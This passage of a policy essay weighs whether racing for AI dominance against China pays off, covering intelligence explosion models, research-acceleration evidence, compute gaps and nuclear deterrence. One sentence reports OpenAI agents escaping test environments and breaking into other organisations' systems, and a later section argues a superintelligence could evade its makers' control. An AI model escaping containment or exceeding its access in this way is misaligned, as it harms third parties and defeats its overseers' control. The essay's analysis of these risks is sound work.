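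If two companies follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the leader becomes 64 times as capable, although the follower is still six months behind. Ord gives this widening gap as a reason why AI that improves AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

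Even a much milder process would matter. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds that technology in general would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

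### The condition for speeding up

AI can do research without making research accelerate, because the remaining problems may get harder faster than the researchers get better. Ord sets out a common way to model this, which economists adapted from the theory of economic growth. It assumes that AI already does research as well as people do:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the AI, meaning how much research labour it gets from each unit of computing power. C is the amount of computing power and δ is a constant. The other two symbols are the brakes:

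- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well research can run in parallel. Twice as many researchers usually get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose computing power stays fixed and efficiency, A, doubles. The company now has twice as much research labour, which multiplies its output by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas are harder, which divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling lowers it by about 13%, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

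If λ stays above β forever, A reaches infinity on a definite date. In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years. The table draws this path as a smooth curve and adds a rival that follows the same path six months behind.

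| Years since the start | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 3.75 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 times |
| 3.94 | 64 | 7.1 | 9 times |

The two look evenly matched for most of the four years. Nearly all of the leader's advantage appears in the last few months, so a small gap before then would be little help in predicting what followed.

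Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to reach infinity. His main addition is the generation time, which is how long one loop takes, from an AI to the better one it helps build. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only so many loops fit into a year, so capability can't become infinite however large each improvement is. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slow loops also make progress.

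He thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would start at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the research cycle, settle into steady growth at machine speed, and finally level off at some limit, such as the supply of chips or training data. If a follower were six months behind, the leader's advantage in capability would grow during the acceleration, then hold steady, then shrink as the leader reached the plateau and the follower caught up. So an intelligence explosion alone would give the leader only a temporary advantage. Whether the leader could make it permanent would depend on what it could do in those months, including militarily.

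How fast rivals could follow also depends on which feedback loops are driving AI progress. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish improvements to AI software, to chip designs and to the factories that make chips. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone needs no new factories, so it could happen inside one company, and they expect it to concentrate power in one company or country by default. An explosion that also depended on making more chips would start more slowly and spread across many countries and industries, because no single country holds the whole supply chain.

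### Objections to an explosion

Rendall and colleagues count the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This corresponds to a high β in the formula. Thorstad also argues that research goes only as fast as its slowest step, and that growth runs into physical limits.

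He also objects that huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller gains in performance. In chess, for example, programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly as computing power has grown exponentially. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this objection. Chess ratings are logarithms of another natural measure of strength, based on the odds of beating a given player, and progress on that measure is exponential. There may be no fact about which scale is right, and neither measures what the extra capability allows its owner to do, which is what matters in a race.

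The slowest step in AI research may be testing ideas. According to Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, most of the computing that AI labs pay for goes to experiments, such as checking whether an algorithm still works at a larger scale. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. The formula leaves this out because it treats computing power only as a way to run more researchers. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow an intelligence explosion everywhere, but least in the country with the most chips.

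Thorstad's objections are strong against anything like Solomonoff's four-year path but weaker against a tenfold speed-up that lasts a few years, which would be enough to turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

### What happened in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published two of the strongest signs of acceleration. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

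Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used losses that OpenAI had published for its own models, tested on its own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual relationship between scale and loss would suggest a slowdown. Better methods probably explain part of this, but the data cover only one company and do not separate methods found by AI from those found by people.

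OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives more direct evidence about AI doing AI research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness limits how much they speed up research. If agents instantly did 46% of all the work and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go less than twice as fast.

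Google DeepMind looked for an overall speed-up and didn't find a significant one. AI wrote most of the company's production code in October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He said this in an interview without published measurements, so the October finding deserves more weight, though it may already have been going out of date.

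None of these results shows whether an explosion has begun. Ord proves that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether growth will become explosive unless one assumes a particular form for the growth curve. He is also wary of time horizons, because a model could reach an unlimited horizon by becoming perfectly reliable at the tested tasks while still lacking other abilities. He suggests tracking how long the leading companies take to complete the loop, and thinks governments might require them to report it.

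### How a follower catches up

A follower can skip much of the leader's research by copying the results in one of several ways. Such copying weakens claim 1.

A rival could shrink an early lead by stealing a model's weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies the file has the model. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and could overtake the United States if it was willing to be less careful. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, contrasts weights with the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. States could control those materials, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them endlessly.

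Rivals can copy a leader's algorithms through published papers, reverse engineering, researchers who change jobs and spies. The same review gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending a fraction of what the leading American labs spent.

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into what it builds with its own chips, talent and data and what it derives from the United States, including through smuggled chips. They think distillation deserves the most attention within the American-derived part, because it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively fixable.

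Rivals can narrow a lead by using openly released models, because when a company publishes its weights, every rival can start from them. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that one Chinese model, Yi-34B, had almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. Chinese companies have since released strong models of their own.

Most of these methods bring a follower close to the leader without putting it ahead, because the leader must build something before anyone can copy it. The gap could stay roughly constant in months even if the leader is accelerating, since each stronger American model also gives Chinese labs better material to work from. If the leader slowed down, the follower might too. *America First* (2026), a commentary on the release of a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, accepts that the Chinese teams are extremely talented but argues that pacing American progress would probably slow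 open models elsewhere.

An intelligence explosion would change which of these methods worked. A company whose best model was speeding up its research might keep the model to itself, leaving rivals nothing new to distil or download. Theft would still work and would be worth far more, because a single stolen file could wipe out a lead equal to years of ordinary progress. That is why some of the analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect any such advantage to be short-lived. Claim 1 is therefore most plausible if progress is fast and the leader's security is good. Fast progress looks more likely than it did a year ago, but in 2024 Aschenbrenner called it essentially trivial for China to infiltrate American labs.

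### The gap in months

Estimates from late 2026 put Chinese models between three and nine months behind American ones. They measure different things:

- Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), compared models on cybersecurity. Its figure is for models with downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese.
- The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), put the lead of the American frontier labs at six to nine months.
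- Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models open to the public.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap to as much as nine months.

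Raschka's figure, the lowest, rests on general benchmarks, where a model trained on a rival's answers may look stronger than it is in practice. Comparisons of released models can also miss part of the American lead because the leading labs keep their newest models in-house for a while, though a Chinese lab could be doing the same.

A lead of a given number of months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. METR first estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a leader three months ahead would have a time horizon only 1.3 times as long as its rival's. The next table repeats the calculation for other leads and for the pace METR reported in November 2026.

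| Gap between leader and follower | Advantage if time horizons double every 7 months | Advantage if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6.5 months | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |

If the gap held at six and a half months between these two dates, the advantage would have grown from about two times to three and a half times. So claim 1 can be modestly true even while Chinese companies fall no further behind in months. But the advantage would be much too small to give dominance by itself, and Ord's warning about time horizons applies to it too.

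### The gap in computing power

The American lead in computing power is far larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. Wang put the ratio at roughly seven to one in November 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) used ten to one and estimated that concrete safety rules would reduce that lead by perhaps 1–2%.

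China can be only months behind the United States because training a frontier model takes a small part of a country's computing power. RAND pointed out that even American companies used only a fraction of theirs for such training. A country with a sixth as much can therefore carry out a comparable training run if it concentrates its chips, but it can't run as many experiments, serve as many customers or support as many rival labs. Epoch AI adds that scarcity pushes smaller labs towards risky ideas that save a lot of computing, which larger labs may avoid because they lose more when a run fails. The gap in months thus mostly reflects how good each side's best model is, while computing power determines how many copies of it each side can run.

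A lead in chips matters more as AI gets better at research. Extra chips already help human researchers run experiments, and once AI does the research, extra chips also let a country run more AI researchers. A country with a ninth of America's chips would have about a ninth of its AI workforce, even if its best model were just as good.

Aschenbrenner forecast that China would outbuild the United States in computing power. He thought that China's chip factories were already good enough, and that Nvidia's chips performed only two to three times better for the money than Huawei's. He expected electric power to be the main limit on the largest data centres. He thought the American lead in algorithms might be worth a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but he expected Chinese spies to steal it.

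By late 2026 the situation was nearly the reverse. The United States had an overwhelming lead in computing power, but its models were only months ahead of China's. According to the review of his forecasts, most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track by May 2026, including the one that power would hold back the American build-out. But China hasn't outbuilt the United States in AI computing. A November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, the years it considers crucial for an intelligence explosion.

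Aschenbrenner was more accurate about copying, although distillation and open releases now get much of the attention that he gave to espionage. His forecast could still come true if the Chinese government fully committed itself. American policy could also help China catch up. Aschenbrenner had expected tighter export controls, but the Trump administration scrapped one major rule on chip exports in May 2025, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China for a 25% payment to the US government. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes the controls as still at a crossroads. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs and so benefits from limits on them, describes one scenario for 2028 in which tighter controls preserve the American lead, and another in which Chinese companies use loopholes to catch up.

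### Forethought's case that the lead can bear a slowdown

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in October, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can probably slow its frontier AI research without losing to China, because its real advantage is a lead of several years in computing power. Parrack calls this slowdown "pacing", which means running frontier research below its top speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs spend on it, while continuing to use AI. The analysis assumes that pacing would make AI safer.

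The analysis puts that lead at nine to one. A leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't run perfectly in parallel, Parrack estimates that the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power (a λ of about 0.5 in the formula above). An American lab with twice its rival's research computing would then work about 1.4 times as fast. Its lead would grow by about five months of Chinese progress each year, and it could use the rest of its chips for safety and security.

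With nine times China's computing power, the United States would also have more AI at work. If China put half of its computing power into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units to 0.5, where China's total is 1). If four American labs each matched China's research, the ratio would still be 14.

Parrack adds that a sprint may not be faster. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its agents escaped from their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Slower progress would give American labs time to protect themselves from spies, and Parrack thinks the lead is largely an illusion without that protection.

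One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its chips while American companies can't. If America has nine times as much computing power as China, as estimated, a single project with all of China's chips would match an American lab with one-ninth of the American total. A lab with a fifth of the total would have 1.8 times as much computing power as the Chinese project, but by the square-root rule it would be only about 1.3 times as fast. Pooling would therefore remove most of America's advantage in research speed. It wouldn't reduce America's advantage in how much AI it can put to work, and could increase it if the Chinese project used so many chips that China had few left to run the resulting systems.

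Another objection is that export controls could fail while the United States was slowing down. This is the most serious of the three for an argument based on chips, because the argument depends on the ratio staying high, and Washington has already loosened the controls once. But chips take time to make, ship and install, so the United States would have some warning, which it would not get if a model were stolen.

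The third is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead to China. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap on the computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. That is longer than any of the estimates of China's lag, so Chinese labs would reach the intelligence explosion first if they kept their present pace during that year.

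Whether American companies would keep their lead if they slowed down depends on how much of Chinese companies' progress is independent. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore object to asking how many months behind China is, and instead ask what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. Nobody has measured that. In a slowdown, a Chinese lab that got half its progress from American models would progress more slowly than usual, but a lab with the chips and talent to continue alone would close the gap.

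In terms of the earlier calculation, Parrack's argument implies that holding back would hardly reduce the American chance of winning, so even a racer who dreads losing should accept little extra risk. The faster AI turns chips into research, the stronger this argument is for the United States. An American who is sure that leads grow therefore has less reason than most to fear a slowdown, provided that the lead is in chips. That confidence would be unjustified if China stole the leading model just as an intelligence explosion began. China would immediately have the same AI researchers, and the United States would have only its larger stock of chips with which to pull ahead again.

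## Whether better AI would give military dominance

A country that leads in AI can dominate others only if it turns its lead into weapons and uses them against opponents who fight back, some with nuclear arms. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays give the most detailed account of how a country could do this.

### From automated research to disarmed rivals

He expects a country with superintelligence to have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, making a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade. At that pace, an army could go from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

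Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, stealth, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

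Robots would then build what the AI had designed. Aschenbrenner imagines factories that multiply quickly and turn out "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". Finally, the leader would disarm its nuclear rivals. Better sensors would find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones would slip in and sabotage their weapons, and thousands of interceptors would be ready for each missile that survived. He adds that AI might find something completely new, such as a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely.

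How large a military lead an AI lead produces depends on the speed of progress. If a century of advances takes ten years, each year of AI lead gives ten years of military lead, so a military lead of 20 to 30 years requires an AI lead of two to three. The late-2026 estimates that China is three to nine months behind would imply a military lead of 2.5 to 7.5 years. That is a serious advantage but well short of the one he describes in the Gulf. For shorter leads, he argues instead that the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves, before any factories existed, through hacking, small drone swarms that threatened enemy leaders, or new biological weapons.

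### What else decided the Gulf War

The 100-hour ground war came after more than five weeks of bombing. Before that, the coalition had spent about five months shipping its forces to Saudi Arabia, where it had safe bases next to the battlefield. It fought in open desert, which suited its sensors, against an isolated country whose conscripts often had little desire to fight.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone could not explain the coalition's tiny losses. Some US Marine units also beat Iraqi armour with very few losses, even though their older tanks lacked the best sights. Biddle thought that modern weapons made Iraqi mistakes unusually deadly, so the result required a gap in skill as well as equipment. China's army has not fought a major war for decades, so its skill is uncertain, but nobody can assume that it would repeat Iraq's mistakes.

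By 1991 the coalition had also had years to field its weapons and train with them. The US Army had been receiving Abrams tanks since about 1980, and the Air Force had flown stealth aircraft since 1983. A lead in AI models is closer to having the designs for such weapons than to having the weapons. Models are also easier to copy, because a rival can distil one by training its own model on the replies. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can harvest what they need from the publicly released models underneath American military systems, without breaking into the systems themselves.

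The coalition won the Gulf War decisively and drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but it did not gain control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power. The United States later had an even larger technological lead over the Taliban, yet they retook Afghanistan in 2021 after twenty years of war. Aschenbrenner could reply that robot police and mass surveillance would make occupation easy, but the Gulf War is no evidence for that.

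### What nuclear weapons changed

For military comparisons, the most important difference between Iraq and China is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon explains why this matters so much in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

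Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that step. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought this mattered more than the size of the explosions, and Fearon builds on the point. A country with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack, can lose on the battlefield and still destroy some of the winner's cities. Countries protect this ability by spreading their weapons among submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles, some of them carried on trucks, so that no single attack is likely to destroy them all.

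North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have needed a strong ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Now its own arsenal makes an invasion far too dangerous, and America's huge superiority in warheads, tanks and wealth hasn't stopped its nuclear programme. The gap between North Korea and the United States is far wider than the one that a few months of AI progress would open between China and the United States. If a gap that large doesn't bring dominance, a believer in claim 2 has to show that AI would do something that money and conventional arms can't.

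Nuclear powers can still fight each other. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome, and a country defending its own existence usually cares more than one trying to subdue it.

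AI would therefore have to give its owner either a first strike that destroys all the rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against those that survive. The table shows how hard it is to come close enough to either. It gives the chance of destroying every target, whether launchers on the ground or missiles in flight, if attempts succeed or fail independently of one another.

| Chance of destroying each target | 50 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
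|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

In practice the attempts would not be independent. If the attacker's system worked as designed, it might work against everything, which makes complete success more likely than the table suggests. But a single unnoticed flaw could leave every weapon of one type intact. The attacker would have no way to find out beforehand, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Fearon considers this the central difficulty, because the attack would have thousands of uncertain steps and he can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

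### The ways to defeat a second strike

**Finding submarines.** Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and the best submarines are very quiet. AI could be much better than people at combining faint signals from many sensors (sensor fusion). But the sensors would have to pick up those signals first, so the attacker would also have to place a vast number of them in the oceans without provoking a response. The defender could add decoys or keep its submarines in waters it controls. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea that Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

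**Finding mobile launchers.** A satellite may spot a missile truck, but the truck can move before a missile arrives. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, and at 60 kilometres an hour a truck could by then be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of up to about 2,800 square kilometres. AI would help the attacker by tracking launchers continuously and predicting their routes. A defender could counter with tunnels, decoys and randomly chosen routes. The political scientist Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon draws on, argues that combining sensor data on this scale may be impossible for any computer, because decoys can make the problem arbitrarily hard. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because results about hard computing problems usually concern the worst case and often rest on unproven assumptions, while the attacker only has to solve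 the case it faces. But the defender can use decoys to make that case harder.

**Sabotage by drone.** Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones would avoid the delay by waiting beside their targets. Drones that small carry little energy, so something larger would have to bring them most of the way, and they would then have to stay hidden near guarded bases until ordered to attack. If a guard found one drone, the whole plan could be exposed. Ukraine showed in 2025 that part of the idea works when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers. The attack did not affect Russia's submarines or missiles. Fearon instead cites it as evidence that a country that fears being disarmed could smuggle weapons too.

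A cyberattack would require no new factories. An attacker could try to damage the weapons or cut the communications that carry the order to fire. Fearon expects either effect to be temporary in most cases, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government. The main defence is an air gap, which keeps a system physically disconnected from outside networks. Air gaps can fail, as when the malicious program Stuxnet got into an Iranian plant that had no internet connection and damaged its uranium centrifuges. Some nuclear communications also have to travel by radio, and Fearon suggests protecting these with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. If a table is truly random, secret and never reused, no amount of intelligence or computing power can recover the message from the signal alone.

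**Missile defence.** Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99%. That was a major success against conventional warheads, but if the warheads had been nuclear, the remaining 1% would have meant three nuclear explosions. The defender also has to cope with decoys, weapons that change course unpredictably in flight, and an opponent who can build more missiles. Countries can deliver bombs in other ways too. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. If missile defence became perfect, Fearon expects nuclear powers to consider hiding small bombs inside the rival's territory, and asks why smuggling them in should be harder than smuggling drugs.

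Aschenbrenner's case is stronger if the methods work together. Suppose a first strike destroys all but three of a rival's missiles, each with one warhead, and defences stop each of those with 95% probability. The chance that at least one gets through is then 14%. A leader who thought the alternative was permanent subjugation might accept that risk of losing at least one city. Fearon still thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, because the gain would rarely seem worth the danger. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

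Fearon's argument covers only countries whose weapons are "well-postured", meaning dispersed, hidden and ready to survive an attack. It also depends on the defender responding in time. New submarines take years to build, and an intelligence explosion could upset the balance sooner. His cheaper answers, such as decoys and smuggled bombs, would be faster and wouldn't require AGI. Missiles that can't receive orders after launch and bombs hidden in foreign cities would preserve deterrence, but they would also lead to more accidents and misunderstandings. So an AI lead that failed to bring dominance could still make nuclear war more likely.

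In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they think a rival can do, so fear of a disarming strike can lead them to attack first even if such a strike isn't feasible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the Cold War remedy to AI itself and recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks on it.

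### What a lead could still win

Deterrence protects the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and, less reliably, the allies they promise to defend. A country with a large AI lead might dominate many of the others without having to disarm a nuclear power, so claim 2 is much easier to believe about them.

Fearon expects AI to affect disputes with nuclear powers over territory that neither side would risk its cities for. He points out that early use of drones recently helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russia. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes moving forces easier to hit.

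Losing such a dispute would be serious but not permanent, so it belongs with the smaller of the two losses in the earlier model, which was set at 0.1. A reader who thinks that losing Taiwan or the trust of Asian allies would be worse than this can raise that number. In the worked example, a person who gives each of the first three claims a 70% chance tolerates a 16% risk at 0.2, compared with 14% at 0.1.

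Fearon worries most that AI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. If it did, some of the world's eight billion people would certainly try, and the United States and China would have a common enemy. He also expects AI to make propaganda more effective and to deepen distrust, which is already a problem in democracies. Winning the AI race would not protect a country from either threat.

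### The reply that nobody can bound superintelligence

A believer can answer that a superintelligence would find a way round Fearon's countermeasures that no human strategist has thought of, just as nobody in 1900 could have planned a defence against nuclear missiles. Aschenbrenner relies on this argument when he speaks of "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine". The military theorist Ben Zweibelson goes further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that conventional strategic and military frameworks can't contain or manage AGI at all. He expects AI to exceed human abilities within a decade.

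Fearon anticipates the reply and compares it to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could hack nuclear command systems, he argues, countries could air-gap them. If it could get around the air gap by brainwashing the operators, he has no answer, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems. If it could build a perfect missile shield, countries could smuggle their bombs. If it could detect every smuggler, he says only that "that would really be something."

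He then proposes some limits that would bind any intelligence:

- The laws of physics hold. No AI will send a signal faster than light.
- Nobody can predict a private coin toss without information that they don't have. If a general chooses between two plans this way, the enemy can't know which until the order goes out.
- Complex events are too sensitive to small, invisible causes to forecast exactly. He doubts that AGI could say whether China and the United States will be at war in 2028.
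- Large groups of people with conflicting aims are hard to coordinate, and some of the difficulty is mathematical. For example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, so AGI can't discover one.

These limits rule out less than Fearon's argument requires. If a missile truck's crew chooses between two roads by coin toss, an attacker can't predict which one it will take, but with enough drones could watch both. An attacker can also win a war without forecasting it exactly. The limits do rule out certainty about the outcome, and that matters a great deal to a leader considering a nuclear first strike, because a failed strike could lead to the loss of several cities.

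The appeal to the unknown also creates a problem for the racer who makes it. If superintelligence can defeat every precaution Chinese generals might take, it can presumably defeat the precautions of the American engineers trying to control it. Bauschard (2026) makes this point in *The Race to What?* against Dario Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead, and asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI that powerful. Fearon adds that no accountability mechanism would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with such powers. A racer can avoid this problem only by assuming the AI would want to serve its makers, so that its power would not threaten them. Ensuring that is the central unsolved problem of AI safety. The more powerful a racer thinks superintelligence is, the higher both e and the estimated danger should be in the earlier calculation.

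If Fearon persuades someone to lower the probability of claim 2 from 70% to 20%, and the other figures stay the same, the probability that a rival's win is decisive and permanent falls from 34% to about 10%. The tolerated risk in the worked example then falls from 14% to 9%. That risk can't fall below 6.4%, however unlikely claim 2 becomes, because the example also includes a cautious project's 5% risk and some harm from losing an ordinary competition.

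### From a model to a fielded force

To turn a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a working weapon, somebody has to put it in a budget, sign contracts, test prototypes, build factories, find materials and train the people or robots who will use it. The army then has to work out a doctrine, an agreed way to use the weapon alongside everything else it has. Fearon counts thousands of small decisions along the way, made by people who disagree about what they want and don't tell each other everything they know.

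Faster research shortens only part of the time it takes to field a new weapon. Suppose a weapon takes 12 years to go from idea to trained units, including three years of research and design. If AI makes those three years go ten times faster and changes nothing else, the weapon arrives after 9.3 years. For a century of military progress to happen in ten years, every step has to go ten times faster.

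Doctrine can matter as much as equipment. In 1940 France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, but the Germans had worked out how to combine theirs with aircraft and radio. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, cites the German military as one that adapted its practices well to new technology. It contrasts this kind of change with the Industrial Revolution, which altered the foundations of national power far more, but in waves over decades. OpenAI similarly argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, was a commercial navigation tool that transformed naval warfare. Given this history, the country that makes the most of AI has good reason to expect more power, but less reason to expect it within months.

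Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the building. He may be right in the long run, but ordinary factories would have to make the first generations of robots. He himself allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to leave the others far behind. If China's models are less than a year behind, China would have equally capable AI for most of that decade, and the advantage would then depend on how much AI each country could run and how much it could manufacture. America has about nine times as much computing power as China, which would help it run more AI, but China has the larger manufacturing base. Bauschard complains that people who treat model capabilities as decisive overlook manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances.

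Governments can also waste an advantage. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for explaining how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence as AGI develops. Discussions of winning often leave out the possibility of loss. A country that put AI into its army and power grid faster than it could secure them would give its enemies more to attack. The distrust that Fearon fears would do the most harm in open societies, including the United States, the country most likely to build AGI first.

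In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor et al., 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani extend the point about slow steps to the whole of society. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of their effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They treat this delay as the starting point of the analysis, since a country can reform its trials. Applied to armies, their view suggests that the decisive advantage might go to the government that reforms its procurement, even if its models are slightly worse. Fearon reaches much the same conclusion from military history. He thinks the most important military effect of AGI may lie in who uses it to make their defence industry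 radically more efficient, and that this depends more on society and government than on AI.

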